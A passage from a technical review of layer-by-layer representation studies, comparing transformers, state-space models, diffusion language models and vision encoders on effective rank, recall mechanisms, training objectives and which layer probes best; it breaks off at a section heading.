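Ben-Artzy and Schwartz pooled about 500,000 token states from 1,500 web texts and measured the effective rank of the whole set at each layer. They compared two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, with the state-space models Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, respectively. The state-space models had higher effective rank at every depth except the final layers.

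First tokens may account for much of the variance along the single dominant direction in the transformers. The paper doesn't mention excluding them, and they made up about 0.3% of the sample. If their vectors all pointed the same way and were 100 times as long as those of other tokens, they would produce about 97% of the variance. Massive activations can make their vectors even longer.

When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the directions with the most variance, probes for facts lost about as much accuracy in Mamba as in the transformers. The dominant direction thus doesn't seem to hold an unusually large share of the factual content, which fits the explanation that it mainly separates first tokens from the rest.

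They also tested how far they could compress a hidden state before the model's predictions suffered. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a vector to r numbers and then reconstructs it. They replaced one token's state with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's output changed. This change varied with depth in a similar way in Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, with correlations between the two models of 0.86 at r = 64 and 0.91 at r = 512. These correlations exclude Mamba's last layer, which was far more sensitive to compression.

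The two families also place the same tokens near one another. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other. The overlap was high at matching relative depths. Pythia's neighbourhoods resembled Mamba's after about 4% of Pythia's training, whereas the overall shape of Pythia's cloud of token representations took about 25% to settle.

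A second study of shared content is much weaker evidence. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which describe each hidden state by a few active features from a large dictionary. The study matched each of 12,288 features in Mamba-130M to the most similar of 32,768 in Pythia-70M and called 99.98% of them aligned. The similarity score was the number of tokens on which both features fired, divided by the number on which at least one did. Pairs counted as aligned if they scored above 0.35, and none scored above 0.412.

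Two unrelated features that each fired on 52% of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the threshold from the observed scores and had no chance baseline.

### Attention layers inside a hybrid

Jamba2-3B interleaves attention and Mamba layers, so researchers can compare their effects on the same residual stream. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that each attention layer lowered effective rank and increased the share of the largest direction, and that the Mamba layers after it gradually reversed both changes. Differences in training data cannot explain this contrast because both layer types are in the same model.

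The paper also reports that IsoScore, another measure of spread, rises at the attention layers. The paper defines a higher IsoScore as a more even spread, so this rise contradicts the other two measures and the paper's conclusion. This is probably a mistake in the text.

Other hybrids do not show the same pattern on every measure. Hoang and colleagues found that attention layers in Zamba2 and Qwen3.5 did not reduce effective rank more than recurrent layers did, but they did reduce the exponential of matrix-based entropy, which uses squared singular values. The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, if a layer changes the singular values from 10, 2 and eight values of 0.1 to 12, 2 and eight values of 0.2, effective rank rises from 2.19 to 2.49, but the squared version falls from 1.19 to 1.15.

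Massive activations could be involved here as well. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes isolated spikes before the sparsely placed full-attention layers of such hybrids and plateaus through the linear layers between them. But in Jamba2 the dominant direction strengthens after an attention layer and then declines, so the timing doesn't match exactly.

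Pure SSMs also show first-token effects. Mamba has no attention weights, but the weights T(t, j) play a similar role. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports an attention sink in FalconMamba-7B, where the first token's sink score grows with depth and dominates in the last layers. The SSMs lose their lead in effective rank at roughly the same depth, although a sink doesn't by itself mean that the first token's vector is long.

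### Why Mamba's curve can look flat or steep

In the earlier comparison by Skean and colleagues, Mamba-370M had lower entropy than BERT and no valley as deep as Pythia-410M's. They describe Mamba's curves as "flatter, more uniform", but in the caption of the same figure they write that both Mamba and Pythia show pronounced changes. The figure covers three measures, so the two descriptions may refer to different ones.

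A flat curve seems hard to square with the losses that Hoang and colleagues found in Mamba, but the studies measured different things:

| Study | States in one calculation | Singular values | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Squared | Wikipedia |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | About 500,000 tokens from many texts | Not squared | Educational web pages |
| Hoang and colleagues | All tokens of one input | Not squared | Seven datasets |

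The Mamba model that Skean and colleagues measured was also much smaller than those in the later studies. No published comparison shows which of these differences matters most.

The two later studies agree fairly well. On AG News, Hoang and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4B's effective rank was highest at the output, at 0.424, while Mamba-1.4B's fell from a peak of 0.497 to 0.199. This matches Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that SSMs have a higher effective rank than transformers except near the end. All three studies are compatible with Mamba lacking Pythia's deep valley in the middle layers and narrowing in the late layers. The first-token problem mostly affects the transformer results.

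### Recall in models with matched training

In each comparison above between separately trained models, the training was not fully matched. Pythia, GPT-Neo and the Mamba and Mamba-2 models of similar size share their training data, a public collection called the Pile, but they differ in depth and design details, and Mamba has no feedforward networks. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 had different training data as well. Mamba2 and Mamba2Attn are the closest pair, but the attention layers may not account for the entire gap in their probe accuracy.

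In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used small models for a cleaner test. They trained several designs from scratch on the same synthetic recall task. In a sequence such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the correct next token is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. The actual sequences had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

To trace the route from the earlier C to the answer, Arora and colleagues replaced that C with another key, so the model could no longer solve the problem. They then restored a single hidden state from the intact run, at the input to the second layer, and checked whether the answer came back. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for models of width 256:

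| Model | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value (3) | Restored at the query (final C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the attention model, the first layer attaches the key to its value, so the state at "3" records that it followed C. The second layer then looks up that state. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer performs both steps, so the state at the final C already holds the information the model needs. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, works like the attention model, even though it is an efficient alternative to full attention like Mamba and DeltaNet.

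Where a model stores information affects any comparison of layers that uses a single token. After the first layer, a probe on the last token could find the answer in this Mamba model but not in the attention model, although the attention model is better at the task. The attention model has the information at another position.

Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's first layer. Before the recurrence, Mamba applies a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. In nine of the ten models that learned the task to any useful degree, this convolution carried the key's identity to the next key in the sequence, and the recurrence handled only the later retrieval. Mamba failed to learn the task without the convolution.

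That dependence does not hold in a second task, which uses tree-structured sequences where a key and its value need not be adjacent. Mamba without the convolution reached 93.4% on this task, using the same two-layer route through the value token as the attention model. The same architecture can therefore hold the same kind of information at different positions and depths, depending on the task and on whether the convolution is present.

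Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured how much the convolution matters in models with states of equal size. Their one-layer models had a recurrent state of 1,024 numbers and about 29,000 parameters. With 32 pairs to remember, adding the convolution raised accuracy from 51.8% to 98.3% in Gated DeltaNet and from 15.1% to 59.2% in a Mamba-2 model. Some of Gated DeltaNet's gain was due to a poor learning rate. With a better one, it reached 87.0% without the convolution, while Mamba-2 without the convolution never exceeded 17.2%.

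These are toy tasks, but language models trained on ordinary text behave similarly. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a two-step mechanism in both transformers and SSMs. One head condenses a segment, such as an answer option, into a single token, and a later head retrieves the information the prompt requires from those tokens. The pattern is smoother and less distinct in SSMs.

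An SSM can fail at recall even when its state is large enough for the task. Boesch and Wee found that two-layer recurrent models could not retrieve even 4 pairs from a long stretch of distractors, scoring 2.1% where chance was 1.9%, while a two-layer attention model solved the task. They then trained the same recurrent architecture, with the same state size, by placing the pairs close to the question at first and farther away later. Its accuracy rose to 100%. With this schedule, 7 of 10 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 10 without it.

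## How training objectives and fine-tuning change the pattern

Boesch and Wee trained recurrent models that solved or failed the same recall task depending only on the order of their training examples. The information in a model's layers therefore depends on training as well as architecture. To measure the effect of the pretraining objective, researchers would have to change only the objective, which an early study nearly did.

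### One architecture, three objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers, one each on translation, next-token prediction and masked prediction. All three started from the same weights and used the same English text, taken from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs.

They then estimated how much information each hidden state retained about its own token's identity. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token. This estimate fell from layer to layer in the next-token model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

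In the sentence "The river bank flooded", each training objective requires different information at "bank". The next-token model uses its final state there to predict "flooded", so the word "bank" matters only as far as it helps with that prediction. The translation model passes its state to a decoder that has to choose between the German "Ufer" (the side of a river) and "Bank" (the institution), which requires both the word and its context. The masked model has to predict the token at "bank" itself. During training, the input there is often a mask marker or a random word, so the model first has to gather context and then turn it into a specific token.

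At positions where a random word had replaced the original, information about the random word fell with depth while information about the original rose. The information about the original word must have come from other tokens. The late recovery is harder to interpret when the input was intact, because the clustering estimate can rise without any new information if states of the same word move closer together.

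Voita and colleagues also looked at grammatical labels that describe how a word combines with the words on either side. The next-token model first built up information about the left-hand part of the label, then lost it as information about the right-hand part formed.

Rizwan and colleagues used probes and found that, as with masked prediction, information about token identity partly recovered in the later layers of larger next-token models. However, a probe and a clustering estimate need not give the same curve.

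The three models differed in more than their prediction targets. The next-token model had a causal mask, and only the masked model trained on corrupted input. Rare words had an extreme influence on other tokens in the first layer of the translation model and in all layers of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When Voita and colleagues retrained the translation and next-token models with 10% of input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. This difference between the models therefore probably came from noise in the input rather than from the prediction target.

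### BERT against Pythia

Skean and colleagues attribute the compression valley to next-token training, mainly because Pythia has one and BERT does not. (They also found a valley in an image model that predicts the next patch.) But the two language models differ in much more than their objective:

| | BERT-base | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Masked prediction | Next-token prediction |
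| Attention | Both directions | Causal mask |
| Training text | Wikipedia and books | The Pile |
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Normalisation | Post-norm | Pre-norm |

The difference in the last row could account for the result by itself. Post-norm keeps token vectors similar in length, so BERT could hardly develop the very long first-token vector that causes Pythia's valley, whatever its training objective.

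### Where the best layer falls

Batra and colleagues trained probes on every layer of 25 models, with 66 to 581 million parameters, and recorded which layer did best. The median depth of that layer was 73% for BERT-style encoders, most of which use masked prediction or a variant of it, and 92% for BERT-style encoders with further contrastive training on sentences. It was 54% for decoders and 17% for sequence-to-sequence models such as T5, which read text with an encoder and write with a decoder.

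These medians combine different tasks and pooling rules, which can matter more than the objective:

| Models | Task | Vector given to the probe | Median depth of best layer | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked encoders | Classification | Average | 32% | 56 |
| T5-type models | Classification | Average | 8% | 18 |
| Contrastive models built on T5 | Classification | Average | 8% | 12 |
| Contrastive models built on T5 | Classification | Last token | 83% | 12 |
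| T5-type models | Multiple choice | Last token | 38% | 18 |
| Decoders | Multiple choice | "CLS" token | 42% | 24 |

For masked encoders, how early a layer came close to the best score also depended heavily on the task. A layer in the first third of the network came within one point of the best score in 60.4% of classification runs, but in only 3.1% of runs on rating sentence similarity.

Batra and colleagues report that contrastive sentence models peak early when the probe receives the average of the token states. Their figures come from Sentence-T5 and Instructor, which are both built on T5, and ordinary T5-type models peak at the same depth. The early peak may therefore be inherited from T5 rather than produced by contrastive training.

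We can learn little about next-token training from the decoder result. Batra and colleagues tested decoders only on multiple-choice questions and masked encoders only on other tasks, so the difference in tasks could explain the gap between 54% and 73%. Half of the decoder runs also used the "CLS" token, which comes first in BERT. If it also comes first in a decoder, the causal mask prevents it from receiving any information from the question, and the probe can only guess. The scores are consistent with this, since the best layer in these runs beat the last by an average of only 0.005. Batra and colleagues call their training categories descriptive, not causal.

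### Changing the objective partway

A closer test keeps the model and data the same and changes the objective for part of the training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) starts from a French encoder with 22 layers and about 150 million parameters, already trained with masked prediction. One copy trained on 10 billion tokens of mostly biomedical text with next-token prediction and a causal mask, then returned to masked prediction for 1 billion tokens. The other copy trained on the same data with masked prediction throughout.

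They compared the two copies layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA), and divided each difference by the difference between two masked-only runs with different random seeds. In layers 0 to 7, changing the objective made 5 to 44 times as much difference as changing the seed. In the middle and upper layers, the ratio was close to 1.

A ratio near 1 does not prove that the objective left those layers alone. CKA differences cannot exceed 1, and two masked-only runs already differed a lot in the upper layers, so the ratio had little room to rise there. The second experiment is more informative. Touchent and de la Clergerie froze blocks of layers during one phase of training and measured the average score (F1) on eight biomedical tasks:

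| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked prediction throughout | 58.9 |
| Next-token phase, then masked prediction | 61.6 |
| Same, with layers 0–7 frozen in the next-token phase | 59.3 |
| Same, with layers 8–14 frozen in the next-token phase | 61.2 |
| Same, with layers 0–7 frozen in the final masked phase | 61.2 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the lowest layers were frozen during the next-token phase. But the experiments did not include a masked-only run with those layers frozen, so the lower layers might matter for any training on a new domain, whatever the objective. Copying layers 0 to 7 from the better finished model into the masked-only one did not transfer the gain. It slightly lowered the masked-only model's score on a diagnosis task, presumably because the layers above had adapted to different input.

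Besides changing the objective, replacing the masked phase with a next-token phase added a causal mask and extended the loss from 30% of tokens to all of them.

### Diffusion language models

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, learns to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens is masked. It writes by starting from masked positions and filling them in over many steps, with attention in both directions. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaDA with the next-token model Qwen2.5-7B and with Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and then went through diffusion training.

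In LLaDA, layers 1 to 13 each barely changed the direction of the hidden state, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between neighbouring layers. The later layers changed it more. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream had this plateau, and Dream's similarity curve closely followed Qwen2.5's.

Goel and colleagues then skipped the layers that changed the hidden state least, never two in a row. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept on GSM8K:

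| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 82 | 91 | 101 |
| 4 | 94 | 42 | 18 | 68 |
| 6 | 94 | 6 | 4 | 22 |

Most of the layers skipped in LLaDA were in the first 40–60% of the network. In next-token models, removing early layers usually does the most damage.

Goel and colleagues credit the diffusion objective for LLaDA's tolerance. The results for Dream show that diffusion training alone is not enough when a model starts from next-token weights. But LLaDA also differs from Dream in its training data and has 32 layers instead of 28, and no comparable model trained from scratch was available. The way LLaDA generates text may also help. It runs the whole network again at every step, so a poor prediction for a masked position can improve before the token is fixed.

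The models group differently under the logit lens. According to *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), predictions form abruptly at certain layers in both LLaDA and Dream, but gradually in two smaller diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early layers can hardly predict tokens directly, while late layers do much better, as in next-token models.

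Goel and colleagues found rare "sink tokens", whose vectors often have lengths above 1,000, in their plots of LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5, though they give no separate figures for each model. If LLaDA has them, very long token vectors can arise without next-token prediction or a causal mask. A vector that is long enough relative to the rest would also lower LLaDA's prompt entropy, as in the compression valley, but Goel and colleagues did not measure entropy.

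### When the pattern forms

In Pythia-410M, the earliest layers settle first, while entropy in the middle layers keeps falling throughout training. Skean and colleagues also found that the path from token to token became straighter in the middle layers.

The valley forms early in training. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that in Pythia 410M and 6.9B, the first token's large norm, the attention sinks and the drop in entropy appear together around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then persist. The later decline in middle-layer entropy deepens this existing valley.

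In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took the final token's state from many texts and measured a different quantity, the number of directions these states used, in Pythia and OLMo models. They call this effective rank, but it corresponds to the exponential of matrix-based entropy as defined here. The number collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later shrank again. In OLMo-2 7B, there were further rises and falls late in training.

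The same phases occurred in the intermediate layers. They are separate from the compression valley because the calculation uses only final tokens, which excludes the long first token.

During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly during the later contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that the contraction helps models use longer contexts, but their evidence here is that the two changes happened at the same time.

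They also tested whether the dominant directions contain the information the model needs. Pythia-6.9B answered 89.6% of the multiple-choice science questions in SciQ correctly. Accuracy fell to 32.7% when only the top 50 directions of its final states were kept, but was 90.6% when only those 50 were removed. Entropy therefore depends mostly on directions that this task hardly needs.

### Instruction tuning

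The first stage in turning a pretrained model into an assistant is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In Rizwan and colleagues' embedding tests, instruction-tuned models outperformed the pretrained versions only after about the middle layer. Fine-tuning may still change the lower layers' weights, since the effect of a small change there may become visible only in higher layers.

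*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguished where post-training changes a model's weights from where the effect appears. The study gave six pretrained models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Linear probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the answers worse, reducing their sensitivity (d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations) by 0.34.

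For two of the models, the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, and the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock built hybrids with the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another, and the results pointed to the early layers' weights. Laubrock also copied hidden states between checkpoints at chosen positions. From mid-depth onwards, copying the states of the text no longer transferred the change, but copying the states of the question after it did. Fine-tuning had thus altered early weights, which affected how the model used the text when it processed the question.

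Post-training can also improve a model's answers. On negated statements, probes could detect almost perfectly from every model's activations whether a statement was true, but several pretrained models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed this, mainly by changing weights in the middle layers.

### Training for embeddings and for reasoning

LLM2Vec turns a decoder into an embedding model by removing the causal mask, training the model to predict masked tokens, and then applying contrastive training. A supervised version adds training on labelled text pairs. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with its unsupervised and supervised LLM2Vec versions. Small typing errors changed the embeddings less in both versions than in the original. Prompt entropy was higher than in the original for the unsupervised version and lower for the supervised one.

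The first result is unsurprising, because contrastive training rewards similar embeddings for altered versions of a text. The entropy results are hard to attribute to a single cause, because the unsupervised version changes both the attention mask and the objective. In Llama 3 8B, entropy also depends heavily on the length of the first token's vector, so a change in that vector could account for either shift. Evidently, embeddings can improve without entropy moving in a particular direction.

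To study reasoning, Skean and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, which was fine-tuned on answers that include their intermediate steps (chain-of-thought fine-tuning). Prompt entropy was higher in the maths model and varied less between examples. They conclude that chain-of-thought training helps a model keep more context.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of chain-of-thought tuning, because Qwen 2.5-Math also had extra pretraining on mathematics, and either stage could have raised the entropy. A cleaner test would start with the model after that pretraining and compare it before and after chain-of-thought tuning. Even then, a shorter first-token vector could explain any difference in entropy.

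Li and colleagues looked at later training stages separately, using checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, both increased the number of directions in use at the last layer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, reduced that number, and the model's answers also became less varied.

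This doesn't necessarily conflict with the higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math, because Li and colleagues measured how the final tokens of many texts differ, while Skean and colleagues measured how the tokens within one text differ. The last-layer result also doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to the middle layers.

### What a controlled test would need

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) released five pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder trained on masked prediction and a decoder trained on next-token prediction, with the same data, architecture and training recipe. Comparing entropy at every layer within these pairs would avoid most of the differences that complicate a comparison of BERT with Pythia.

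The pairs also show that the first objective has lasting effects. After 50 billion tokens of masked training, a decoder with 1 billion parameters still did worse than an encoder with 400 million on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Another matched comparison, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), found that bidirectional attention during pretraining tended to help, most of all in question answering, but that next-token models matched or beat masked ones at labelling individual tokens. Task scores alone do not locate these effects in particular layers.

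Even matched pairs leave the objective tied to the attention mask. Three of the four combinations can be trained:

| | Causal mask | Attention in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Ordinary decoder | Trivial, because the model can see the answer |
| Masked prediction | Possible, using only the context on the left | Ordinary encoder |

Training a model to predict masked tokens while using a causal attention mask would separate the effects of the objective and the attention mask. Comparing this model with the decoder would show the effect of the objective, and comparing it with the encoder would show the effect of the attention mask. If the valley depends on a first token that can attend only to itself, this model should have a valley despite its masked training.

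The number and position of the tokens that contribute to the loss would also have to match. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, computing the loss only at later positions removed most attention sinks. A fair comparison could apply the next-token loss to a random 30% of positions, the share that a masked model would predict. Each version would also need several random seeds, entropy calculated with and without the first token, and probes with the same tasks and pooling.

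## Layer-by-layer studies of vision models

BERT and Pythia differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate how the pretraining objective affects a model's layers. Image models look like a better test, because researchers have trained much the same transformer on human labels, captions, masked patches and next-patch prediction. The first layer-by-layer comparisons still gave conflicting results about whether the last layer is best, partly because researchers probed for different things.

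### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network combines each point of an image only with its close neighbours, so distant parts of the image cannot interact until many layers later. A vision transformer (ViT) can attend across the whole image from the first layer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the two designs using models that had mostly trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. They measured the similarity of every pair of layers with centred kernel alignment:

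CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K holds the dot products between the activations for every pair of images at one layer, and L holds the same for another layer. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables after centring. It equals 1 when both layers arrange the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Lower and higher layers were very similar in the ViTs but had little in common in the convolutional ResNets. Skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each sub-layer, explain much of the similarity in the ViTs. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without skip connections in a single block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by about 4%.

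Like BERT, the standard ViT has a CLS token, and the classification loss applies only to that token's final state. In the first half of the network, the CLS state passed mostly through the skip connections while the patch tokens received large updates. In the second half, the CLS token received the large updates and the patch tokens passed mostly through the skip connections. Patch tokens in the last layer still resembled the image patch at their own position, and linear probes on single patch tokens from that layer classified images poorly. Raghu and colleagues also trained a ViT to classify from the average of its patch tokens. In that model, a probe on one patch token from the top layer did about as well as a probe on the average of them all. The accuracy of a probe on a ViT's last layer can therefore depend on which tokens the probe receives and how the model was trained.

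### Generative models and the case for autoregression

Models that generate images have long been an exception to the rule that later layers are better. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces this back to networks that learned to colour greyscale photographs, whose middle layers classified images better than their last ones. Middle layers also did better in iGPT, which predicts the next pixel, AIM, which predicts the next patch, and later models that generate images or predict video.

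A likely reason is that recognising an object is only a step towards the output. Identifying a lion helps a model predict the next patch of its mane, but the final state has to specify colours and textures and no longer has to include the category "lion". The earlier neighbour measurements on iGPT fit this explanation, since images of the same class lay closest together at about 40% depth.

Skean and colleagues compared five vision transformers by probing each layer for the ImageNet-1k classes. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of them:

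- ViT, which trained on labels
- BEiT and MAE, which reconstruct masked patches
- DINOv2, which learns to give matching outputs for altered views of an image

Only AIM peaked earlier, and it also had a valley in entropy. They concluded that autoregression, which means predicting the next element from the earlier ones, causes both the valley and the early peak in images as well as text.

One autoregressive model is weak evidence for a general rule. MAE is also a poor contrast because its pixels come from a separate decoder that users discard, so the last layer in the comparison is not the one that has to describe pixels. The choice of dataset matters even more, since ImageNet is close to the data the four other models were trained on.

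### A contrastive model with its best features inside

Bolya and colleagues at Meta trained a model called PE core on 5.4 billion pairs of images and captions, then on 22 million videos. Its contrastive loss trains it to match each image with its caption. The largest version has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers. They froze its weights and tested its layers on classification and spatial tasks, and as the visual input to a language model.

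PE core's last layer was not its best for most tasks, and it did very poorly on some. The autoregression account implies that the last layer should have done best, because PE core does not predict patches in sequence. The table compares the best layer with the last one on three spatial tasks. Tracking follows an object through a video, segmentation assigns each pixel to a category, and depth estimation predicts how far away each point is.

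| Encoder | Tracking score, best → last | Segmentation score, best → last | Depth error, best → last (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2-3B | 54.7 (54% depth) → 29.3 | 41.6 (83%) → 31.9 | 0.311 (67%) → 0.326 |
| DINOv2-g | 58.5 (100%) → 58.5 | 48.7 (93%) → 48.4 | 0.279 (68%) → 0.290 |
| PE core G | 56.8 (64%) → 42.8 | 41.5 (88%) → 38.6 | 0.249 (78%) → 0.309 |
| PE spatial G | 61.5 (100%) → 61.5 | 49.3 (98%) → 48.9 | 0.262 (92%) → 0.275 |

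(PE spatial is a retrained version of PE core, described below.) DINOv2's last layer performs well here, which is consistent with Skean and colleagues' result. But when Bolya and colleagues connected DINOv2 to a language model, its scores on answering visual questions and locating objects peaked in the middle layers and then fell. Even within one model, the best layer therefore depends on the task.

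PE core's tracking score peaks at layer 32, and its attention maps suggest that this is because attention changes at the next layer. Up to layer 32, patches attend mostly to their surroundings. From layer 33, every patch attends to a few background tokens, which seem to collect information about the whole image. The tracking test matches patches between frames by the similarity of their hidden states, with no training, so the score falls when some of those states no longer describe their patch's location. Tasks with a trained decoder can use the collected information, and performance on most of them peaks later. Bolya and colleagues describe the last 18 layers as a decoder for global information. They infer this from the attention maps and the depth of the tracking peak, rather than from an experiment that removes the background tokens.

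In a more controlled training experiment, they started from an ordinary contrastive recipe for a 24-layer ViT and added changes one at a time, holding the data and the amount of computation fixed. They tested each model's layers on object detection. Together the changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points. The last layer's score stopped improving after the first change, a gradual increase in image resolution. Larger batches and a higher learning rate, which help the model fit the contrastive loss, did not improve the best layer.

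When an extra attention block replaced the simple readout that forms the model's final embedding, the best layer moved deeper into the network. One explanation is that the new block took over work that the last layers had been doing. If so, part of the apparent decline near the output depends on where the designers chose to end the encoder and begin its output head.

### Moving the features to the output

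Bolya and colleagues then retrained PE core so that users could take the last layer. For language tasks, they discarded the last three layers, connected layer 47 to Llama 3.2 3B through a small network, and trained the whole system to predict text about 70 million images, documents and videos. Afterwards, the last remaining layer was the best in every category of language task, including grounding (locating the object that a phrase describes), although the training data had no grounding examples.

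For spatial tasks, they used the original model as its own teacher. The last layer of a copy learned to reproduce the output of the original's frozen layer 41, even with 75% of the patches masked. This improved detection, segmentation and depth estimation, but not tracking, so they added a second teacher, SAM 2.1, a segmentation model that outlines the object at any chosen point. The copy learned to match SAM's pattern of similarity between patches.

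The resulting model, PE spatial, is in the last row of the table. Its last layer beats every layer of PE core on tracking and segmentation, so the retraining must have added something as well as moving existing features. On depth estimation, its best layer is slightly worse than PE core's. The version trained with only layer 41 as a teacher gives clearer evidence that useful features were already present.

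### Which layer to give a language model

Many vision-language models pass the hidden states of an image encoder to a language model, so their designers also have to choose a layer. Before the full retraining, Bolya and colleagues tested three candidates with a 3-billion-parameter language model and 20 million training samples:

| PE core layer | Documents and charts | Captioning | Visual questions | Video questions |
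|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

Layer 47 has the best average, but nearly all of its lead over the last layer comes from documents and charts, where the model has to read text. The last layer is best for captioning, which makes sense for an encoder that learned to match images with captions. Tests on photographs alone would give a designer almost no reason to avoid the last layer.

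Even though the encoder's weights could change during this test, the last layer fell 9 points short on documents. Layer 47 is at 94% depth, so "intermediate" here refers to a much later layer than the one at 64% depth that suits tracking.

### Probing inside a block

To judge how useful a layer is, the studies above tested its output, the residual stream after the complete layer. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, also probed the vectors that a layer produces along the way. A pre-norm block offers eight of them, and a follow-up by an overlapping team in November 2026 counted how often each one gave the best result:

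| Abbreviation | Vector | Share of best results |
|---|---|---|
| LN1 | Normalised copy that enters attention | 6.3% |
| MHA | Output of attention | 7.4% |
| RC1 | Residual stream after attention | 3.7% |
| LN2 | Normalised copy that enters the feedforward network | 9.3% |
| FC1 | Expanded vector before the activation function | 0.4% |
| Act | Expanded vector after the activation function | 64.8% |
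| FC2 | Output of the feedforward network | 2.2% |
| RC2 | Residual stream after the whole layer | 5.9% |

The March study used one ViT with 86 million parameters and fed its CLS token to the probes. With each vector taken at its best layer, Act scored highest on 7 of 11 datasets, including all five with artificially damaged images. It scored 63.4% on images with speckle noise, against 59.8% for the residual stream, but 85.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, against 92.1% for the residual stream.

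The November study covered 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, from the ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2 families, and 18 image classification datasets. This time Odonnat and colleagues averaged the patch tokens and left out the CLS token. They defined the gain at layer ℓ and vector m as

g(ℓ, m) = accuracy(ℓ, m) − accuracy(last layer, RC2)

The largest gain over layers, with m fixed at the residual stream, measures how much choosing a better layer can help. The largest gain over vectors, with ℓ fixed at the last layer, measures how much choosing a better vector can help. Searching over both together improved results by up to about 10 points. Across the 270 combinations of model and dataset, choosing the vector generally helped more than choosing the layer.

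All these figures are for oracle choices, made after scoring every option on the test data. A search over 24 layers and eight vectors picks the best of 192 scores, some of which will be high by luck. The smallest test sets have about 2,000 images, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. But luck does not explain why the vector matters more than the layer, because there are only eight vectors to choose from and at least 12 layers.

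Once chosen, a fixed rule requires no further choices on the test data. One such rule, taking Act at the last layer, improved on the usual residual stream in 63.7% of the 270 cases and recovered 41.9% of the oracle gain. The best layer of the residual stream, itself an oracle choice, recovered 31.9%. But in the smallest ViT, the rule lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, because Act deteriorates sharply in that model's final layers.

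### Why the activation vector might do well

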